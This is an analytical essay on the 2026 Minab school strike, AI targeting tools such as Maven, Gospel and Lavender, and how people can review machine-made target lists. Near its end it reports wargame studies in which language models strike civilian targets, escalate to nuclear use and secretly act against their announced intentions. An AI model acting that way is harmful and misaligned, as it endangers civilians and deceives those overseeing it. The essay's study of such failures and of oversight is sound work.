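American forces appear to have missed evidence of all these kinds before they struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The fullest public account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article by Bloomberg journalists. They interviewed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously and said there were limits on what they could share.

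The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Sources differ on when the building's use changed. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, cites visual investigations that found the building marked as a school on maps from 2013 or earlier. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images show dividing walls and separate entrances that seem to have been finished by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. These dates are compatible if the building became a school before it was fenced off.

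The American targeting database still listed the building as a Guard facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in a tool that wasn't linked to the database. Staff also reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes earlier press coverage.

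The fault extended beyond Minab. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was ten or twenty years old. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. But a picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch, and nobody has publicly explained this discrepancy. The picture may have been poor, or perhaps nobody looked at it closely, in which case a newer one might not have helped.

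### The last days before the strike

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that the demand left less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, leaving only days to assess and approve over a thousand potential targets.

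Staff loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, including assessing how each target served the objectives. People involved in the investigation said Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

Several people could still have caught the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for image-recognition software to compare old and new pictures in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did, or whether Central Command requested vetting, the optional check by the wider intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official quoted in The Decoder's summary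 found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

Confidence in the classification reportedly stayed high at every stage. Lawyers, imagery specialists and commanders could each approve the target in good faith, but if they all relied on the same entry, their approvals added little evidence that the entry was correct.

Haste made a late discovery of the error less likely, and the law excuses haste less here than in an emergency. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets differs from responding to an attack, especially when a state chose to start the operation. Still, haste doesn't explain why nobody corrected the entry during earlier reviews.

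### The missing civilian-harm review

No specialist in civilian harm examined the site before the strike. The Pentagon had built up teams for this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth's cuts reduced the programme from about 200 people to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team from ten to one. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. The officials told Bloomberg that the group was also deliberately kept out of planning and operations, so more staff alone might not have led to a review.

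Such a review had become routine, though it was not mandatory. The specialists would map where civilians live, work and study, estimate who might be present, and propose less dangerous ways to attack. Former staff told ProPublica that this work would have begun months before the war and included updating the no-strike list. It is still unknown whether the school was on that list.

This work might have caught the error because it starts from the town, so someone listing the schools in Minab could find the building without opening its military record. The officials were more cautious, and it is unclear whether the usual checks would have led anyone to question this site.

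Opponents of the programme argued that the law of war and the targeting rules already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. The ordinary rules did already require verification, but misidentification is a common failure under them. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. The same researchers found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is only a correlation, but it does not support the fear that protecting civilians makes forces less effective.

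### How many people died

The missiles struck during the morning session. The provincial governor put the time at 10.45 a.m., an hour after the American and Israeli campaign began (Amnesty International, 2026). Parents were on their way to take their children home, according to the Washington Post's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg reported two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while Iranian reports described at least three.

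Early death tolls were higher than later ones. In March, Iranian health officials reported more than 165 dead and state media at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the number at about 180. Iranian media also give 168. The Minab prosecutor later listed 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* printed both 156 and 168 in November. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The lower figures are close to one another, but there is no final count.

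Some people doubted the Iranian figures altogether. In March, the journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*) that only sources tied to the regime had given a toll, and asked what 65 boys would be doing in a girls' school. Many reports call it a girls' school, but the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls. The list comes from an Iranian official, so it can't establish whether the numbers are accurate, but it shows that the presence of boys is no reason to reject them.

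### What the UN found and what the Pentagon has not released

The UN's evidence is separate from the officials' accounts. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its report in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* quotes the mission's description of the school as "clearly identifiable".

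Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission determined the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door, but it doesn't show what the people who chose the building believed it was. AI Realist, a commentator's blog, mentions an Al Jazeera investigation that raised the possibility of a deliberate attack on a school, but argues that the cause was outdated data. The classification error and the 2019 note that officials later described support that explanation.

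The mission used a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the proof needed for a criminal conviction, and its findings do not bind states. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so they could add little about what happened inside Central Command. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead an investigation. Admiral Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was nearing its end and had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. By September, officials were saying it had been nearly complete for months.

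CNN reported in July that another review had stalled. According to Sputnik's account of that report, *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), the first two phases of the damage assessment took less than a week and confirmed American responsibility, but the Pentagon never authorised the phase that would have examined the causes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the central target database, usually does that work. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the story, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also carried CNN's report of a delay. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March whether Maven helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon cited the open investigation and gave no public answer.

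### Who or what failed

Much of the first coverage focused on whether Claude had chosen the school, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*. No public evidence establishes that a language model proposed the site. The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but even if that is right, the school may not have been one of them. The officials said the site came out of Maven as a recommended target, but they didn't say which part of the system recommended it or how much staff had already decided.

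A language model could have been involved in different ways, or not at all. Albergotti describes its work in Maven as scanning and summarising documents. If it read only the targeting database, it would have accurately summarised a wrong entry. If it read the 2019 note but left it out of its summary, it would have made a serious mistake of its own. Investigators would need a log of what the model read and wrote to find out what happened.

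The officials' complaint covered the AI in Maven generally, not just Claude. They said that some Central Command staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where this expectation came from. It may have come from the product itself, since software that combines more than 150 inputs into one picture can easily seem to have checked them against each other. The officials' account doesn't show how many people believed this, or whether anyone skipped a check because of it. They also named AI as one of several causes, which NDTV's headline about an "AI kill chain" obscures.

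Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the human analysts who compiled the target list over many years and missed or failed to record publicly available information. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can process much more information and a simple internet search might have prevented the strike. That may be true of a system set up to make the search, but Central Command had advanced AI on the day and it did not prevent the strike.

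Crootof blames the institution, arguing that the Pentagon had developed practices to prevent this kind of mistake and then abandoned them. American forces also destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 through a series of human and technical errors, long before anyone put a language model into targeting software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

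A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence points to an error by its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They also said that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides. A contract can settle who is liable for outdated data, but an officer who has never read it may still trust what the software shows. Palantir employees work at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so the company had some opportunity to correct the misunderstanding if it knew about it.

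These explanations are mostly compatible. If someone had copied the 2019 note into the targeting database and changed the entry, the school would probably have come off the list whatever software Central Command used, so the failure to maintain the record is the most basic cause. An essay reposted by the Palestina Komitee adds that other people built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. This is plausible, but without the Pentagon's report, outsiders can't tell whether a slower process would have caught the error or approved the same strike a week later.

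### The checks added to Maven

Palantir has since built functions into Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions look for factors that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

That is the only public evidence that the functions work, and it is weak. The source is anonymous, and the statement doesn't include the number of anomalies or whether any of them would have led to a wrongful strike. It also omits how many errors the functions missed and how many sound targets they flagged.

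Those last two numbers determine whether staff can use such a check. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 target folders are wrong. A program that catches 4 of the 5 but also flags one in ten of the good folders would give reviewers about 104 to examine. At 15 minutes each, finding those 4 errors would take 26 hours. If developers make the program less sensitive, so that it flags only one in a hundred of the good folders, the review might take only 3 hours, but the program might catch only 2 of the 5 errors.

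The sources the program can reach matter at least as much. In Minab, the targeting database contained the error, while the evidence against it was in an unconnected tool, satellite pictures, public maps and business listings. A program that reviewed only the database entry and the summaries written from it would have found them in agreement. To catch such an error, it would need access to the other sources and a way to give one contrary note more weight than several reports that repeat the old classification.

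Image recognition could also help by detecting changes at a site, although Maven's published record at recognising objects is poor. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The software may have improved since, and spotting a new wall by comparing two clear pictures is a different task from recognising a vehicle in rain.

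In February, some staff believed that Maven would warn them about bad intelligence, and the new functions give them better grounds to believe it. If reviewers treat the absence of a flag as a sign that the intelligence is sound, they may check less than before, making any error the program misses more likely to get through. The screen could reduce that risk by listing the sources the program searched, the date of the newest one, and the systems it could not reach.

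The Pentagon could test the functions on old cases with known answers. Minab's record would be a good first case, provided that the program is limited to the systems Maven could access on 27 February.

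## Reviewing the list of proposed targets

Even if every record on Minab had been up to date, someone would have had to decide which buildings in Iran counted as targets, how sure staff had to be before nominating one, and which ones reviewers would look at first. By the time an officer reviews a list, those decisions have determined much of what forces will strike.

### Decisions that come before the list

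In the missile-truck example, suppose staff ask a model for every site that supports the missile force. If "supports" means repairing launchers, the list might contain two sites. If it means servicing any vehicle the force uses, the list would also include a civilian garage that once changed the tyres on an army truck. The model would have followed its instructions, and an officer who checked whether the garage had changed those tyres would find that it had.

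Definitions of people work in the same way. Just Security's *"Hunting" the October 7 Attackers* discusses a Wall Street Journal report on an Israeli campaign to kill or capture everyone who took part in the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The targets range from a man who drove a tractor through the border fence to senior Hamas leaders. A definition based on what people did on one day puts them all on the same list, whatever they have done since.

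Software that scores candidates also needs a threshold score above which a candidate goes on the list. The order of the list then matters whenever staff run out of time. If a model ranks forty yards and reviewers get through ten, they have in effect rejected the other thirty without looking at them. The list will also omit the army's new repair site if no report mentions it, and because it contains only targets, it won't include the option of waiting a day, which was the best one in the earlier example of five courses of action.

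### Why most of the people flagged can be civilians

A system that seems accurate can still produce a list made up mostly of people who are not combatants. Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people contains 10,000 combatants, and a system flags 90 per cent of them and 2 per cent of the other 990,000 people. The list then contains 9,000 combatants and 19,800 other people, so 31 per cent of those listed are combatants.

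The wrong entries outnumber the right ones because combatants are so rare in this city. They make up 1 per cent of the population, a share statisticians call the base rate, so the odds that a randomly chosen person is a combatant are 1 to 99. The system flags 90 per cent of combatants and 2 per cent of civilians, so a flag multiplies those odds by 45. That is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds to 45 to 99.

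"Ninety per cent accurate" can therefore mean that the system flags 90 per cent of combatants, as in this example, or that 90 per cent of the people it flags are combatants. An officer deciding whether to trust a name on the list needs the second figure.

Staff can raise that figure by raising the threshold. The numbers below are also invented, but most scoring systems have this kind of trade-off.

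| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of the list who are combatants | Combatants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6,000 | 1,980 | 75% | 4,000 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 1,000 |
| Loose | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% | 500 |

A person has to decide which of these rows is acceptable, because the data alone can't determine which is right. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one finds 3,000 more combatants but also puts 17,820 more civilians on the list. Lowering the threshold again is much worse, because it adds 30,200 names, of whom only 500 (fewer than 2 in 100) are combatants.

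The choice of threshold should depend on what happens to people on the list. If a flag only prompts an analyst to start investigating, even the loose threshold may be tolerable, although it would waste a lot of work. If a flag is close to an order to attack, even the strict threshold would put 1,980 civilians at risk. A commander who shortens the review without raising the threshold therefore puts more civilians at risk, even though the software hasn't changed.

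### What a second source adds

Suppose staff then check every flagged person with informants, who confirm 80 per cent of the combatants and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the civilians. If the informants' mistakes are independent of the system's, the middle list shrinks to 7,200 combatants and 990 civilians, so 88 per cent of the people on it are combatants. Another equally accurate source, whose mistakes are independent of both, would leave 5,760 combatants and about 50 civilians, raising the share of combatants to more than 99 per cent. But the two checks would also remove 3,240 of the 9,000 combatants whom the system flagged, and some of them will go on fighting.

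These gains nearly disappear if the second source uses the same data as the first. For example, the system might flag a plumber because of old contacts on a used phone he bought from a fighter. A second program that reads the same phone records would find the same contacts and confirm the flag. The plumber's file would then cite two sources, so he would look more suspicious than before. If the second program confirms 95 per cent of the flagged combatants and 90 per cent of the flagged civilians, 17,820 civilians stay on the list and the share of combatants rises only from 31 to 32 per cent.

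Many real sources fall between these cases. An informant may name the plumber only because soldiers have been asking about him. Shared software makes such overlap harder to avoid. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands an Israeli military data unit, says approvingly that "everyone is holding the same system with the same data". That helps a headquarters and a pilot coordinate, but when one checks a target with the other, both may be reading the same entry.

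### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known lists of this kind come from the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which deals with people. Neither is known to be a language model. Press accounts and Human Rights Watch (2024) describe older kinds of machine learning that look for patterns in surveillance data.

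Most of what outsiders know about how staff used these tools comes from people who spoke anonymously. *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published with Local Call in November 2023, relies on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One of them said that his unit was judged by how many targets it generated. The investigation also includes some official figures. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its new targeting system produced 100 in a day. The IDF said that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, but that total doesn't show how many the Gospel suggested.

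The same investigation shows how much a review can depend on the definition of a target. According to the IDF, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. One source said that staff were told to look for high-rises where half a floor could be linked to Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said that every such attack had a legitimate military target. Both statements could be true. If half a floor is enough to make a tower a target, a reviewer can confirm that Hamas uses the half-floor without considering whether that use justifies destroying the rest of the building.

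+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) draws on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Nobody has published how many of those people the IDF attacked. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The IDF then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

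A senior officer identified only as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army assumed any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. In the invented city, if half the wrongly flagged people were women, this check would remove 9,900 of them and raise the share of combatants from 31 to 48 per cent. If the system had flagged mostly men, the check would have almost no effect. It also could not catch the error B. called the most common, in which a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

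### What the 90 per cent covered

If the sources are right, staff took the sample from people the system had already marked, which made the 90 per cent the more useful of the two possible figures. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list should not have been there. But the figure applied only to the threshold and definition in force when staff drew the sample, and B. said that both changed. On days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower ratings. When the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the system marked civil defence workers and police officers.

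A broader definition of "combatant" can also make a system look more accurate. Suppose 5,000 of the 19,800 civilians flagged in the invented city are police officers and rescue workers. If staff count them as combatants, the share of "correct" names rises from 31 to 49 per cent, even though the list is the same. The reported check may have had this problem. +972 Magazine describes it in one place as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere counts people outside Hamas's military wing as errors. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the system's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.

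The order in which people were attacked may have depended little on their importance. The officers said software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, tracked marked people and sent an alert when one entered his home. Whoever went home first could be bombed first. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

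Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another said that in a war there was no time to investigate every junior militant. B.'s comparison is fair, since grieving analysts also make mistakes, but nobody has published an error rate for the human process that Lavender replaced. The argument about time is legally as well as morally difficult because, as Human Rights Watch points out, the law presumes that people are civilians, and an acceptable error rate across a list doesn't resolve a doubt about one man on it.

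A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald and based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, gives a less uniform picture. Two interviewees said that the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction was cut from two to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained staff attacked people without any corroboration. With the invented figures above, the share of combatants would fall from 99 per cent with two separate confirmations to 88 per cent with one and 31 per cent with none. The real shares are unknown, but they would also have fallen if the confirmations had helped to identify combatants.

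The Post reported that vetting a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. B.'s figure of 20 seconds may describe only the last check on junior suspects, or the practice in a different unit. The +972 Magazine sources also disagree about timing. One said that mass attacks on junior militants ended after a week or two, but others say the army gave permission to adopt Lavender's lists at about that point. It would be unwise to assume that any one officer's account describes the whole campaign.

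The Post also reports that soldiers checked targets by obtaining photographs of people in their homes and using face recognition to compare them with images in Lavender's database, so the check was not independent of Lavender. A match could show that the man in the house was the man on the list, but not that he belonged on it, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members. The Lieber Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, considers whether face recognition also feeds Lavender. If it does, one false match could put a man on the list and a similar one could then confirm him as a target.

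### The Israeli account and what outsiders could check

The IDF rejects most of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives whom the IDF may attack. It also said that it uses no AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist. According to a longer account by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must independently examine the basis of the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the particular attack. The account also says that neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

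This procedure would resolve most of the concerns about thresholds if staff followed it, since a wrong suggestion would only waste some of an analyst's time. But a written rule is weak evidence that tired staff followed it in the first weeks of a war. The anonymous officers describe what staff did in those weeks, but six or a dozen witnesses cannot show how often staff broke the rules.

The IDF's denial about prediction is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The same officer said in a lecture that his team ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or something with the same underlying technology. The IDF could be right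 that Lavender only stores and compares records, but one of its own officers has described a system that does what the IDF said none of its systems do.

Human Rights Watch established that the IDF has a tool with the function reported for Where's Daddy?, but it could not document when or where the IDF used any of these systems, or what other intelligence it used with them. The figures of 37,000 names, 90 per cent and 20 seconds still depend on the journalists' sources. The Post's interviews support the reports of scores and reduced checks, although some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

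*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, urged caution because the IDF had given nobody independent access. Quoted in The National (2024), he said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. This fits the reported facts well, since officers chose the definition, the threshold and the length of the review. But those rules were much more dangerous with software that can fill a list overnight than they would have been when analysts produced 50 targets a year.

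### When a language model writes the list

The same arithmetic applies to language models because it depends only on how rare the targets are and how often the system misclassifies targets and non-targets. A loose definition and pressure for more targets also have the same effects. The difference is that a language model may return names and reasons without a score.

Staff can write down a threshold of 70 out of 100, notice when someone lowers it to 60, and measure how many more errors follow. An officer who asks a language model for the ten people who matter most to the missile force has set no threshold, and the model may well return ten names when the evidence supports only three. "Matter most" is also the only definition of who belongs on the list. One officer may mean the most senior people and another the most active, and unless the software saves the question, nobody can later find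 out which kind of list the officer requested.

Staff can at least test whether the ranking is reliable. They can give the model the same records in a different sequence, or rephrase the question slightly, and see whose rank changes. If a man is third on one list and thirtieth on the next, his rank depends more on how the records or question were presented than on what the records show about him.

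The reasons are harder to test. An older system might have given the plumber a score of 71. A language model might write that he has been in contact with two known commanders, has changed phones twice since spring and recently moved into a building the group uses. This reads like an analyst's case, but the contacts may belong to the phone's previous owner, and many people in a city under bombardment lose their phones and move house. A source told +972 Magazine that people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war, and a book by Unit 8200's commander listed frequent changes of phone and address among the signs that could raise a person's rating. A reviewer can judge the model's paragraph by how many civilians it would also fit. If it would fit 10,000, it is weak evidence, however specific it sounds. If the model has already ranked the plumber third, it will probably also write reasons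 that support that rank.

Language models do have advantages for this work. The Post reports that Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that Israeli software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. A model that reads the whole conversation has a better chance of telling them apart. It can also cite the record behind each statement, so an analyst could open the phone's history and see that the contacts ended before the plumber bought it. An analyst given only a score of 71 could not check this. The citations don't help if reviewers read the model's paragraph without opening the records, and experiments can measure how often that happens.

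### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should have the evidence against striking each target in the same folder as the evidence for it. For the plumber, that would include his trade, the date he got the phone, and the fact that he never called the commanders himself. If staff found no evidence against a strike, the folder should list where they looked. A language model can help with this search, but someone has to make it cite actual records. Otherwise it can produce a few vague doubts about anybody, and reviewers will soon stop reading them.

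The reviewer should also see which candidates the system rejected. When the model has ranked forty yards and put ten on the list, an officer can look through the other thirty and perhaps find a better target, or a reason to think the model used the wrong criteria. This doesn't work when the system rates a whole population. In the invented city, the middle threshold leaves 971,200 people off the list, including 1,000 combatants, so a random sample of 1,000 people left off would include about one combatant. Reviewers would learn more by looking at people who scored just below the threshold, or by checking how the system rated fighters whom staff know about from sources the system can't access.

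Staff should also keep records of the targets they reject. Human Rights Watch describes the tool in the 2023 presentation as learning from people already labelled as militants and from a much larger group with no label. Such a system starts with no confirmed civilians, which makes it difficult to count the people it wrongly flags. Each person an analyst clears could help fill that gap. These records would also help settle arguments about conduct. The Cipher Brief, defending the IDF against a New York Times article, complains that the article left out the many proposed strikes that commanders cancelled or suspended. A published count of those strikes would be good evidence that review had some effect.

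Finally, reviewers should check names from low in the ranking. Suppose that in the invented city 90 per cent of the 3,000 highest-rated people are combatants. Just 24 per cent of the remaining 25,800 would then be combatants, but a team that sampled only the top 3,000 would report excellent results. The sample should therefore include people just above the threshold. If officers want to lower the threshold because targets are running short, reviewers should first sample the names this would add. With the loose threshold, one or two in every 100 of those names would be combatants.

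An officer who approves files one at a time is unlikely to discover that a list is unreliable, because a single file looks the same on a reliable list and an unreliable one. The person who reviews a sample of the list needs the authority to reject all of it, including names that someone has already approved.

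## Reviewing the plan of attack

If the walled yard stays on the list after review, planners have to write a course of action and estimate the harm to civilians. They should also consider whether something less than a strike would be enough. Later choices build on earlier ones, so a commander who wants to change one part of a finished plan may have to ask staff to redo most of it.

### What a plan adds to a target

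An invented plan for the yard might rest on these assumptions:

| Part of the plan | Assumption behind it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Strike tonight | Missile launches resume tomorrow | Watching the yard for a day |
| Use a large bomb | No aircraft with a smaller one can arrive tonight | A weapon that would spare the houses next door |
| Attack at 2 a.m. | The workshop is empty at night | An hour when the drivers are out |
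| Approach from the north | Air defences to the south still work | A safer angle for the houses |
| Expect two civilian deaths | Only four guards sleep in the yard | Sending the case to a higher commander |

The first row matters most. If launches won't resume for three days, another aircraft could bring a smaller bomb, and staff would have time to find out who uses the yard. But a commander who sees only a plan for tonight may mistake a planner's guess about the deadline for a fact.

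The approach to a target can also commit other units. Colonel John Ohlund leads the US Air Force's team for new battle management software. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release by Henley, he explains that a bomber may have several ways to reach a target, each with its own risks and its own need for refuelling, surveillance or attacks on air defences. Once those units are moving, a late change of direction is harder to make.

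Human planners and language models both leave assumptions out of their briefs. A language model may also write "launches are expected to resume tomorrow" in the same tone whether it found this in an intercepted message or assumed it because information was missing. A reviewer needs to see where each assumption came from and which parts of the plan would change without it.

### The collateral damage estimate as a model's output

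A language model can change a collateral damage estimate without calculating any blast effects. It may supply the number of people in the building, when they are there, or what the house next door is used for. Other software then turns those inputs into a casualty figure that looks like the result of an engineering calculation.

The expected civilian toll can decide who reviews a strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, urban strikes with an expected toll of 35 civilians went as high as the Secretary of Defense for review. American forces called this number the non-combatant casualty value. If the estimate is too low, a strike may therefore never reach the people who would have examined it most closely.

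Suppose the threshold for the yard is 10 deaths and the bomb would kill half the people sleeping there. The estimate is 2 deaths if they are four guards and 15 if they are 30 drivers. Planners who see a one in five chance that the yard belongs to a bus company might report only the average, 4.6. That is below the threshold, despite a 20 per cent chance of 15 deaths. The commander should see both estimates and know that they differ because the planners are unsure who sleeps there. The average hides that uncertainty, which is the most important one to resolve. The commander also needs this information for the legal weighing of harm against military advantage.

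### Drinkall's simulated air wars

Drinkall also tested which targets language models choose for themselves. In each simulation, six unnamed countries fought over 14 turns, and one model played all six. On each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30, and the next turn began with a summary of everyone's moves. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

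Half of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets and five on dual-use targets, such as bridges and ports, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The other five were on a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a simulated casualty value, the average toll of three real attacks on similar places. The values range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a city.

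The benchmark has four metrics. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and the dual-use target rate is the equivalent for dual-use targets. Both are counts, despite their names. The mean casualty value is the average simulated toll across all strikes of both kinds, and the maximum is the toll of the worst strike in each simulation, averaged across simulations.

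| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes attacked places that the law protects. Llama made significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini, but GPT-4o's count was not clearly different from either. Llama also scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on typical and worst-case harm. The differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. Drinkall concludes that a force choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. That seems right if the differences also appear in the versions that forces use.

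A simulation allows up to 252 actions, and Llama's civilian strikes were about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. An officer who checked ten of its choices at random would most likely have found no civilian strikes. This is a reason to test planners over hundreds of decisions before relying on a few good examples.

The expected harm of an average strike also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The models may have become less careful over time, but the simulated wars were also getting worse, and the design can't separate the two. Drinkall acknowledges other limitations. A menu on which half the actions are strikes may encourage striking, and the casualty values don't account for the time of day or how many people live nearby. No human officers played the same wars for comparison. The models also played governments, which is a different job from drafting a plan for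 a commander who has set limits.

### Crisis games from 2024 to 2026

Drinkall adapted the design from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. In that study, according to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models played eight countries each, and every model escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with American national security experts in a crisis with China and found the models more aggressive. Those models are now several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar escalation in 2025 in 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, which have also since been replaced.

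More recent models still escalate in such games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, when a plan was made under a deadline, a reviewer has reason to ask whether the planner would have proposed the same strike without one.

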